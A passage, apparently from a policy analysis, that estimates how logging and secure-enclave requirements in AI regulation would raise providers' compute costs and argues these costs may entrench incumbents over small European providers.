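Others think the burden is too small to matter. Logging costs almost nothing, and The Future Society's cost estimates are all below 1.5% of investment. Abiri adds that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

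A small percentage increase in cost can still take a large share of a thin profit. Suppose computing makes up half of a provider's price and profit makes up 10%. With tuned software, hardware cost rose 5.7% on eight busy GPUs, which would take 29% of the profit if the provider couldn't raise its price. The 64% rise found with standard software would come to more than three times the profit. A provider whose rivals all faced the same increase could pass much of it on to customers, so differences between providers' increases matter more than the average increase.

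The costs therefore seem most likely to entrench incumbents against small European companies that sell high-risk systems, and unlikely to do so under the current state laws. The effect of an enclave requirement would depend on its timing. If it took effect only after the standard serving software included the fixes, small providers would avoid most of the tuning gap without an exemption, though they would still depend on the same few chipmakers.
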